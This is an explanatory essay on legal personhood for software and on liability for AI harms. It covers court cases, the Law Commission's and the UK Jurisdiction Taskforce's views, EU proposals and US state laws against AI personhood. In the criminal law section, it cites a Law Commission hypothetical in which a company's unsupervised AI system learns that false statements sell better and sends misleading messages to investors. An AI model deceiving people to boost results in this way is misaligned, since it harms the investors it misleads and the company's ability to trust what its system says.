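# Legal Personhood for Software and the Responsible Company in Self-Driving Car Law

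## What a legal person is, and what must be decided when software causes harm

A legal person is a person or thing that the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name. Adult humans and companies are legal persons. Software is not, and courts and legislatures that have considered making it one have so far refused. Software now drives taxis in cities, and businesses give it work that employees used to do. They increasingly use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human input. Some of this software will hurt people and break rules. Lawmakers who have written rules for self-driving cars have often made a company responsible, though they differ over which company and how to hold it accountable.

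*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes the basic problem. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and a claimant or prosecutor has to find a human being or a company instead. Sometimes there may be what lawyers call a liability gap, where software causes harm and no person is legally responsible, though someone arguably should be.

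### The bundle of rights and duties

Legal theorists often describe personhood as a bundle of rights and duties. The Law Commission says it commonly includes the ability to own property, acquire rights and owe obligations, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Criminal law adds liability to punishment. The bundle varies from one kind of person to another. A company can own a factory and pay a fine, but it cannot marry or go to prison. In many countries a teenager can own money that her father's creditors cannot take, while her father still has a say in how she spends it.

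The law has not always treated every human being as a legal person. In *Shriomani Gurudwara Prabandhak Committee, Amritsar vs. Shri Som Nath Dass & Ors* (2000), a case about whether the Sikh scripture could hold property, the Supreme Court of India noted that a slave in Roman law was not a person and had no right to a family. In the French colonies, slaves became legal persons only through a statute in 1833.

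Companies are the most familiar example of the bundle. In England, the Crown or Parliament once had to create each business corporation individually, but later statutes let anyone form a company by meeting set conditions. Most companies also have limited liability, which means their owners can lose no more than they put in. As conditions of limited liability, English law requires a company to register, name its directors and the people who control it, and file annual accounts.

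Indian temple deities hold a narrower set of rights and duties, for mainly practical rather than theological reasons. The Supreme Court of India's *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs v. Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019), the judgment on the disputed religious site at Ayodhya, traces the history. Rulers and private donors had given land to temples for centuries. Managers called shebaits possessed and ran the land but did not own it, and the donors were often long dead. Colonial officials needed an owner to record and tax, and judges needed to stop managers from selling what donors had given for worship. Treating the idol as the owner solved both problems. In 1969 the Supreme Court confirmed that an idol can hold property and pay tax on it through its shebaits.

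The judges recognised the idol, not God, as the legal person that owned the property. One reason, noted by an English court considering a stolen statue in 1991, was that if all temple property belonged to the one Supreme Being, a dispute between two temples would involve the same person suing itself. The idol stands for the donor's purpose, and its legal rights extend only as far as that purpose requires. The Supreme Court of India generalised this to all legal persons, reasoning that recognition does not bring a standard set of rights, so a court must ask why the law recognised a particular person and fit the rights to that reason.

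New Zealand's Whanganui River became a legal person under a 2017 statute, which *Fluid Personality* (Collins and Esterling, 2019) describes as the first legislation anywhere to give a river that status. Section 14 of the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* gives the river "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". Under section 16, however, the Act leaves existing private property rights in the river alone and creates no rights to water, fish or plants, unless it expressly provides otherwise. The river acts through an office of two people, one nominated by the iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river and one on behalf of the Crown. They are not personally liable for what they do in that role if they act in good faith and within their functions.

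Humans act for the legal person in all of these cases. Directors sign for the company, shebaits manage the idol's land and two appointees represent the river. People were already available to make the decisions, and personhood supplied an owner or a party to name in a claim. Software presents nearly the reverse problem, because it can act without a human choosing each step but there is no one to answer for the result.

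### Suing a ship

Maritime law goes further and lets a claimant proceed against an object. In an action *in rem*, Latin for "against the thing", the defendant is the ship. Sir George Jessel, an English judge, explained in 1881 that a claimant could win such a case without anyone naming a human being. American federal procedure is similar. Under the *Supplemental Rules for Certain Admiralty and Maritime Claims*, as printed in volume 500 of the U.S. Reports, a court that finds the conditions met authorises a warrant to arrest the vessel, and a marshal serves it.

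The reason is practical. A ship's owner may live on another continent or hide behind a chain of shell companies, but the ship itself is within the court's reach while it is in port, which may be for only a few days. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes how the court can have the ship sold to pay the claim if the owners do not come forward to defend it.

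Lawyers have long disagreed about whether this makes the ship a person. One theory treats the vessel as a separate being that can make contracts and commit wrongs. On the rival theory, arrest began as a way to force the owner to appear and put up security, and the ship's personality is only a way of speaking. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, later leaned towards the second theory, holding for the purposes of one section of a 1982 statute that an action *in rem* is an action against the owners. The American scholar Bryant Smith, whom the Supreme Court of India quotes, thought the fiction useful because it controls the behaviour of owners and other people, though not of the ship itself.

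On either theory, a court can allow legal action against a thing without giving it the other rights and duties of a legal person. For example, a city could impound a driverless car, and a court could order its sale, without concluding that the car can own a bank account or sign a lease.

### Moral status is a separate question

Whether a machine matters morally and whether the law should treat it as a person are separate questions, though discussions of "robot rights" often confuse them. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), the legal philosopher Visa Kurki asks separately whether an AI has value in itself, whether it could bear legal responsibility, and whether it could buy and sell. Cruelty laws, for example, protect animals and, on one leading theory, give them rights, but lawyers do not class animals as legal persons. Kurki imagines a similar Robot Welfare Act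 that bans gratuitous cruelty to household robots believed to feel pain. The robots would gain some protection but would still be somebody's property.

Moral status doesn't determine legal treatment either. A company has no feelings but is a person in law. In the slaveholding American South, courts could convict enslaved people of crimes while denying them nearly every right, an extreme gap between their moral status and their legal treatment.

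Scholars disagree about whether a legislature can make anything it chooses a legal person. Kurki argues that idols and rivers are not legal persons, whatever a statute or judgment declares, because they have no value of their own and so cannot hold rights. He says the law should attribute an idol's rights to its human administrator. Leibo and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that personhood is whatever bundle of rights and responsibilities a community finds it useful to confer, and they note that the Whanganui statute contains no claim that the river is conscious. The dispute matters to the theories for and against AI personhood, but it has little bearing on an ordinary injury claim, because a cyclist with a broken leg needs someone to pay her medical bills whether or not the car that hit her is conscious.

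### How the law reaches someone for harm

People usually seek compensation by suing for negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and so caused harm of a reasonably foreseeable kind. In a civil court she has to prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely than not.

The Law Commission tests negligence on the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, tested it heavily and followed every applicable standard, and no one can work out why the injury happened. The makers might argue that nobody could have foreseen it. But even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the exact mechanism need not be, so it may be enough that a robot sharing a floor with a baby might hurt the baby. The family could still lose,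 because if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty and are not liable in negligence. Whether that is a gap the law should fill is a further question, since people also injure one another without fault and without anyone having to pay.

Strict liability removes that obstacle because it is a duty to compensate that does not depend on proof of fault. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it causes, even if the cage was well built.

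Product liability applies to those who make and sell things. In 1932, in a case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, British judges held that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to a consumer who never dealt with it. In the 1980s, European countries added a stricter regime, under which the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless. If she cannot practically sue the producer, she may have a claim against the importer or, in some cases, the supplier. One aim was to put the cost on those best placed to reduce the danger and to insure against it. With an AI system, one firm may train the model, another may adapt it, and a third may build the product around it, so it can be difficult to work out which of them is liable for what.

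Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong that another committed. The standard example is an employer whose delivery driver carelessly hits someone while on the job. The employer is liable even if it did nothing wrong itself. The doctrine applies only when someone else has committed a wrong, and software cannot commit a legal wrong because it is not a person. In law, an agent is a person authorised to act for someone else, called the principal, and the agent's acts bind the principal. Software is not an agent in this sense merely because engineers call it an "AI agent".

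Criminal law exists to punish, and the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Most serious offences require a guilty state of mind. The Law Commission gives the example of a company whose AI system sends investors messages that no human checks, and learns that false statements sell better. Misleading investors knowingly or recklessly is an offence in English law. But no employee knew of the false statements, and a company is generally guilty only if a court can attribute to it what some human did and thought. Minor traffic offences are usually simpler, because a driver who runs a red light has normally committed the offence whether or not she saw it, but they still assume that there is a driver.

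Finally, a regulator can take away the licence of a driver or taxi company that should no longer be on the road. This is meant to prevent future harm and compensates nobody. One collision can start all of these processes at once, each with its own standard of proof and its own rules about who the defendant should be.

### How much of the driving the car does

Many new cars can steer and brake themselves on stretches of motorway, but most of them are not self-driving in the sense used here. Engineers commonly use a scale of six levels, from 0 to 5, published by the standards body SAE International. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the car controls both steering and speed, but the human must watch the road throughout and remains the driver. From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged.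 A Level 3 system does this only in limited conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the human may look away but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system also works only within set conditions, such as within one city, but it does not need a human to take over while those conditions hold. If something fails, the car brings itself to a safe stop. Waymo's driverless taxis in American cities are Level 4 vehicles.

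The levels describe what a feature does at a given moment but do not determine who is liable. The same car may offer Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on another, so after a crash it can matter a great deal which feature was running.

Driverless taxis also have remote assistance staff, who sit in a control room and help when a car meets something it cannot resolve, such as a lorry blocking the lane. They might confirm that the car may go round the lorry, while the automated driving system still steers and brakes. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant human steers and brakes directly. A worker who only gives advice is harder to call a driver, though bad advice could still contribute to a crash.

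### The taxi and the cyclist

Suppose a Level 4 taxi has no one in the front seats and one passenger in the back, looking at a phone. The taxi enters a junction on a red light and hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg. One firm developed the automated driving system, another built the car, and a third runs the taxi service, though in practice one company may fill two or all three of these roles. A minute before the crash, a remote assistant had sent the car guidance on how to pass some roadworks.

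If a human had been driving, most of the inquiry would have started with her. She would count as the driver, get the ticket, risk losing her licence and face the cyclist's claim, though an insurer or an employer would probably pay it. Without a human driver, there are four separate questions.

When a self-driving car causes harm, the driver could be the passenger who ordered the trip, the remote assistant, one of the companies, or the automated driving system itself. Statutes settle this by defining the vehicle's "operator", but not all of them define it as the same party.

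When a police officer stops a driverless taxi, there is no driver to ticket, so the law must decide who gets the ticket. If it goes to a company, a fine meant to deter an individual driver may be too small to deter the company.

Suspending a person's licence takes one bad driver off the road, but the software in a self-driving taxi may also be running in every other car of the fleet. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to stop one car or all of them, and whose permission to withdraw.

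The law must also decide who pays the cyclist. She may not know which firm wrote the software, and the evidence of why it missed the light is probably on servers owned by the companies she would have to sue.

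## How courts treat software that acts, invents or makes promises

Judges have dealt with software in disputes over patents, airline refunds, cryptocurrency trades and job applications. In most of these cases they applied the words of a statute or worked out which human being or company was behind the act, so they rarely had to decide what software is.

### Stephen Thaler's inventions and his picture

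The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has brought the best-known cases. He says that DABUS, an AI system he owns, devised several inventions on its own, and he has filed patent applications around the world that name it as the inventor. He and his collaborators want to establish that AI systems can make inventions and that the systems' owners can get the patents. Thaler therefore sought the patents for himself, not for DABUS.

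In the United States, Thaler filed two patent applications in July 2019, for a "Neural Flame" and a "Fractal Container". Inventors there normally have to declare that they believe they are the original inventor, so Thaler submitted a statement on DABUS's behalf. He also filed a document assigning himself all of DABUS's rights as an inventor. The patent office refused the applications because they named no human inventor.

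The Federal Circuit decided Thaler's appeal, *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), on the meaning of the word "individual". Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as the individual who invented or discovered the subject matter. The judges said they did not need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. In ordinary English an individual is a human being, and the US Supreme Court had read the word that way in a case about another statute. The Act also refers to the inventor as "himself" or "herself" but never as "itself". Thaler pointed to sections that use the broader word "whoever", including the one on infringement. The judges replied that a company's ability to infringe a patent has no bearing on whether it can be an inventor.

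The same court had already held that corporations and sovereign states cannot be inventors. A machine with all the rights of a company would therefore still have lost this case, so the judgment settles very little about personhood. The judges also left open whether an AI system can form beliefs, and whether a human who invents something with an AI's help can patent it. They noted that South Africa's patent office, which had granted patents with DABUS as the inventor, was not interpreting the American statute.

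Thaler's British patent applications, filed in 2018, were for a food or drink container and a light beacon for emergencies. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that an inventor must be a human being. Lord Kitchin, with whom the other four judges agreed, found that sections 7 and 13 of the Patents Act 1977 allow no other reading. The Act defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. Under section 7, a patent can go to the inventor, to someone with a prior legal claim such as the inventor's employer, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". Section 13 requires an applicant to identify the person he believes to be the inventor and, if that is someone else, to indicate how he acquired the right to the patent.

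Thaler also argued that he owned whatever DABUS produced because he owned DABUS. He relied on the doctrine of accession, under which a cow's owner also owns her calf. The court answered that accession applies when one piece of physical property produces another, and a concept for a new container is not physical property. Because Thaler had no inventor through whom he could claim, the patent office was right to treat his applications as withdrawn.

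In the court below, Lord Justice Birss dissented and would have let the applications go ahead. He agreed that a machine can never be an inventor, but disagreed with the majority about what the Act required an applicant to state. He thought Thaler had done all it required by honestly stating who he believed had devised the inventions and why he claimed them.

Lord Kitchin said the court was not deciding whether inventions by autonomous machines should be patentable or whether the meaning of "inventor" should expand to cover machines, which were questions of policy. Nobody had investigated whether DABUS had devised anything, because the patent office had to accept Thaler's account of the facts. Lord Kitchin added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

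The third case was about copyright. Another of Thaler's systems, the Creativity Machine, generated a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", and he applied to register the copyright, listing the machine as sole author and himself as owner. The US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously upheld the refusal.

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* concerned the meaning of "author" in the Copyright Act of 1976. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) quotes the court's conclusion that the Act "is best read as making humanity a necessary condition for authorship". The court relied on related provisions of the Act, several of which IP Update's *Human Authorship Required* lists. Under these provisions, copyright is property that belongs to the author from the start, lasts for the author's lifetime and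 can pass to heirs. A machine cannot own property and has no lifespan, surviving spouse or children. In its point about property, the court assumed that software is not a legal person, since owning property is one of the rights that personhood would bring.

Works made with the help of AI may still qualify for copyright after the ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI 'Author' Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) reports that Thaler had waived his alternative argument that he was the author because he had created the machine. Whether someone who builds and uses an AI system can be the author of its output therefore remains open. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) notes that it also remains open whether the US Constitution itself limits authorship to humans. According to the blog, the ruling will probably have little practical effect, because an applicant can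 name as author the person who created, operated or used the AI.

On 2 March 2026, the US Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal is not a ruling on the merits. The justices could still take up the question in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026).

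### A chatbot's promise about a refund

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot had linked to another page of the website that gave the correct rule, but an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

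Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He said that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

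The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been human, since an employer is normally liable for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. Rivers didn't need vicarious liability, though, because he found the airline itself negligent. It owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

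Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, so the decision offers little guidance on what would have counted as reasonable care. That standard could matter to a company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly.

### Trading programs and what the programmer knew

Software can also make a contract with other software while no human on either side is watching. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Its programmer, Mr Boonen, had set the program to sell ether for about ten bitcoin each, far above the market rate, whenever the exchange's list of orders became empty or unusually thin. On 19 April 2017, after Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to its systems, the exchange's software began closing customers' positions and buying ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine then reversed the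 trades, and B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the exchange's rules that made filled orders irreversible.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, under which a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide how this rule applies when nobody on either side knew that a contract was about to form. The judges held that a contract had still formed. They drew on an English case in which the court compared insurance software to a car park's ticket machine, which makes an offer to anyone who puts money in.

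The judges assessed what B2C2 knew by looking at what its programmer, Boonen, knew. The trading programs were deterministic, so the same input should always produce the same output, and a court can work back from what a program did to what its programmer set it to do. The judges asked whether Boonen wrote the program when he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They would also count anything he learned between writing the code and the contract, so a trader who notices the other side's error and deliberately leaves the program running cannot defend himself by saying that he wrote the code earlier.

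The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial judge's similar approach for expecting a programmer, like Nostradamus, to foresee a future mistake. The appeal judges answered that the programmer had to foresee only the type of mistake, not its details.

Quoine lost by a majority, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The majority found that the buyers had made no mistake about the terms, because the programs on both sides had set the prices exactly as their makers intended. The buyers had instead wrongly assumed that the exchange would not malfunction, and in any case Boonen did not know they had assumed this.

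This method depends heavily on the programs being deterministic. An AI agent may respond differently to the same request on different days, in ways that no programmer chose, so its output is much weaker evidence of what any human had in mind. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law on Unilateral Mistakes in Singapore* is about this problem. The Singapore judges did not have to resolve it. They thought that existing law could adapt to algorithmic trading, and that any fundamental redesign might be better left to the legislature.

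### A software vendor as the employers' agent

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that it unlawfully rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs. American discrimination statutes mostly apply to employers, but Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that an employer's agent can count as an "employer". The parties in *Mobley v. Workday* dispute whether Workday is such an agent, and nobody has suggested that the software itself is one.

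In July 2024 a federal trial court in California allowed the claim to go ahead. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the court held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which would make Workday their agent. The court dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency.

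*California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* (Epstein Becker Green, 2024) describes a hypothetical case that the court put to the parties before ruling. In it, a vendor knowingly sells employers a service that automatically screens out everyone who attended a historically black college. The court asked whether anyone would be liable if the statutes did not apply to vendors.

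Workday is a company, so calling it an agent does not change the legal status of software. But Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* reports that the court relied heavily on how automated Workday's AI was and how much decision-making authority it had. On that reasoning, a firm that sold employers only a spreadsheet for sorting names would be much harder to call an agent.

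In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim against Workday to proceed as a collective action, which other rejected applicants can join. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin denied most of Workday's latest motion to dismiss. She let claims under California's discrimination statute continue because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates its screening tools from California, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. By late August the two sides were arguing over evidence before a magistrate judge, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). These rulings concern what the applicants have alleged and what evidence they can get, not whether the tools discriminated or whether Workday was in fact the employers' agent.

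### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

Few cases about harm from AI have reached the English courts, so it is uncertain how existing law applies. To reduce that uncertainty, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group under Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. The statement sets out how the Taskforce expects existing law to apply to harm that nobody intended to cause. It mainly concludes that ordinary contract law and negligence can deal with most of that harm.

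Like the Law Commission, the Taskforce starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that nobody can therefore be vicariously liable for the AI itself, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by another legal person. An employer is still vicariously liable for an employee who carelessly misuses AI.

As a result, a company pays for its driver's careless mistake even if the company itself is blameless, but if software makes the same mistake, the injured person has to find a human or a company that was at fault, or bring a product liability claim. This difference is one source of the liability gaps the Law Commission describes.

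The final version of the Taskforce's statement adds a partial remedy missing from the earlier draft. Some duties are non-delegable, meaning that whoever owes them remains liable even after handing the work to someone else. Hospitals owe such a duty to patients, and employers owe one to their staff. In the statement's example, an NHS trust, which runs public hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that if a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust could then seek a contribution from the developer.

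Non-delegable duties are rare, however. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, trace their defining features to a 2013 Supreme Court decision, under which a body that outsources part of its function is liable for the contractor's negligence. It is less clear whether the body is liable when a software tool fails even though its developer was careful. These duties usually arise in hospitals, prisons, care homes and schools, where the injured person was already in the defendant's care. The doctrine probably gives little help to a stranger whom a company's software injures in the street.

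The Taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models, which other firms adapt to many uses, are unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A firm that builds a narrow application, such as a tool for reading medical scans, is more exposed to liability because it can more easily foresee who will rely on the tool and how its errors might hurt them. A developer might also be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it released a system it knew could cause certain harms, without suitable safeguards, and someone misused it. The Taskforce expects such cases to be rare, and compares the developer of a general model to a knife manufacturer who knows that some buyers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because the misuse of an AI model could be much more serious and widespread.

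Lawyers have drawn different lessons from the statement about highly autonomous systems. Pinsent Masons read it to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A&O Shearman point to the Taskforce's acknowledgement that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable unless the law of negligence and similar wrongs develops further. Both could be true, because as the user does less, the developer becomes the more obvious defendant, but it may also be harder to show what the developer should have done differently.

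The Taskforce's view on chatbots fits the Air Canada decision. A court is likely to treat a chatbot's statement as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. Deceit is harder to establish, because some human must have known that the statement was false or been reckless about it. A human must have been sufficiently involved in setting the system's parameters or objectives, or in deploying it, though nobody needs to have reviewed the particular message. This is close to the approach of the Singapore court, which looked at what the programmer knew.

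The statement does not bind any court, and the Taskforce says it is not legal advice. It may still carry weight, since English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes.

### How directly anyone has asked

Courts have refused to treat software as a person when the point came up, but almost nobody has asked them to do otherwise. Lord Kitchin called it "indisputable" that DABUS was a machine and not a natural or legal person, and he did not understand Thaler to suggest otherwise. The Taskforce likewise assumed, without arguing the point, that software has no legal personality. Moffatt's case, a dispute over less than C$900, came closest to a direct request. The tribunal there read an argument that the airline never explained as a claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

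The question may stay rare because few litigants would gain by raising it. An injured person wants a defendant with money, and a chatbot has none. A company might like to blame its software, but it would be asking a judge to create a new legal person largely so that the company could avoid paying.

A court could in principle recognise software as a legal person, since Indian judges recognised temple idols as owners of property to solve a practical problem. But the judges in Thaler's patent cases would not even interpret the word "inventor" to include a machine. The UK Supreme Court agreed with Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing, who had said in the Court of Appeal that Parliament would have to amend the Act to allow patents for machines' inventions.

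## What legislatures have done about AI personhood and about blaming the AI

Legislators have addressed AI personhood more directly than judges, and they have mostly ruled it out. The European Parliament asked for a study of granting it in 2017 but dropped the idea within four years. In the United States, lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills against AI personhood or related bills since 2022, and four states have enacted one, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). A few other statutes address who is responsible when software makes a contract or hurts someone, without addressing what software is.

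### Electronic persons in the European Union

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider changes to civil law on robots. These included several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, such as compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The most controversial option, quoted by Pagallo (2018) in *Apples, oranges, robots*, was a new legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply when robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with other people. The resolution had no legal force, and its paragraph on electronic persons does not specify where a robot would get the money to pay compensation.

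In April 2018 a group of AI and robotics experts objected in an open letter to the Commission. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and they argued that no existing kind of legal status would suit a robot. If the law treated a robot like a human being, it would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity. The experts said a robot was also unlike a company, because a company has humans who represent and direct it. A trust, in which one person manages property for another's benefit, would still need a human trustee.

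A legislature could answer the point about companies by appointing humans to act for a robot, as New Zealand did for the Whanganui River. But it would then have to decide whether those humans pay for what the robot does, which is the question electronic personhood was meant to settle.

The Commission did not take up the idea. Pagallo notes that its AI strategy of 25 April 2018 did not mention electronic personhood. The strategy instead promised guidance on the existing product liability rules. In October 2020 the Parliament changed its position, stating in a resolution on liability for AI that AI systems did not need legal personality because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It recommended strict liability for those who run high-risk AI systems.

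The Commission's milder proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People harmed by AI in the EU therefore rely on each country's own fault rules and on a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software.

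### The four American laws

In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican in Idaho's House of Representatives, introduced the bill that became the first American law against AI personhood. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces the bill's history through the committee hearings. Nichols mainly worried that campaigners would use personhood for animals and nature to stop people using natural resources, and she said the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her. Her example about machines was a planned robot brothel in Texas, where she said someone was "getting ready to give workers' rights to those robots". Liebman found no sign that anyone had suggested this, only that Houston's city council had banned such businesses.

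Nichols's first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects" without exception. Humans are animals, and a company is arguably an inanimate object, so within a week she returned with a version that specified nonhuman animals and protected companies. The final law, Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), is two sentences long and doesn't define personhood. The first sentence forbids granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The second preserves the status of companies, municipalities and other entities that Idaho already recognised.

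North Dakota's law is often listed with Idaho's, but it works differently. The Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) changed the general definition of "person" in the state's statutes to exclude AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. The original bill would have banned granting personhood outright. It listed corporations and government bodies among the things that could not be persons, though a separate section preserved the status of existing ones. Liebman points out that the enacted version only controls how to read "person" in other statutes and does not prohibit anyone from granting personhood.

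Utah's 2024 law is the most thorough of the four. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) prohibits governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and ten other categories, including weather, plants and astronomical objects. "Governmental entity" includes the courts, the state legislature, local councils and any agency that makes rules or decides cases. The law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of either an individual or a person other than an individual, so it rules out treating an AI system like a company or a human.

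Utah's legislators said little about AI. Campaigners wanted legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake, and the bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, complained that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, filed its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), which challenged the law as vague and unconstitutional. A trial court dismissed the case that May without resolving the constitutional arguments, because it did not consider the dispute suitable for a court to decide.

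Tennessee's law deals only with machines. Its Republican sponsors first proposed that AI, algorithms and machines should not qualify as "persons", "life" or "natural persons". In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), they cited companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates in Wyoming and abroad who had tried to run AI systems for public office. On 6 April 2026 the state Senate removed the definitions of "life" and "natural person" from the bill (LegiList, *SB 837*, 2025). The remaining rule is that "person" in the Tennessee Code does not include AI, an algorithm, software, hardware or any type of machine. The House passed the bill by 93 votes to 2, and it became law later that month (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*, 2025).

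AI Frontiers describes all four laws as bans that will stop judges from recognising AI personhood, which is right about Utah, whose law names the courts, and probably right about Idaho. In North Dakota and Tennessee, the legislatures changed only a definition. A judge there developing the common law, the rules that come from earlier judgments, could recognise a new legal person without contradicting the definition, though she would probably take it as a strong hint not to.

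None of the four laws mentions consciousness or deals with who may run a company. AI Frontiers suggests that someone could therefore set up a corporation and have AI agents run it.

### The bills in Ohio, Oklahoma and Kentucky

Ohio's House Bill 469, which the Republican Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, goes much further than the enacted laws. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient" for all legal purposes and forbid treating them as persons or as conscious. An AI system could not marry, own property, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company. Anything it appeared to own would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

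The bill would also bar AI systems from being held liable and make their users or owners responsible for any harm the systems caused, directly or indirectly. Owners who failed to keep proper oversight could be negligent. Developers and manufacturers could be liable for defects in design, construction or instructions, but not merely because someone misused their system. A parent company would be liable only in limited circumstances, for instance if it had deliberately left a subsidiary with too little money to pay damages. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability.

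These provisions would do little to settle how liability is divided between the companies behind the driverless taxi that hit the cyclist. The bill defines an owner as any person or company that creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system, which could cover both the software developer and the taxi firm. It does not define "user", so one of the companies might argue that the passenger was one. Strohacker's summary also leaves it unclear whether an owner who took every reasonable precaution would still have to pay.

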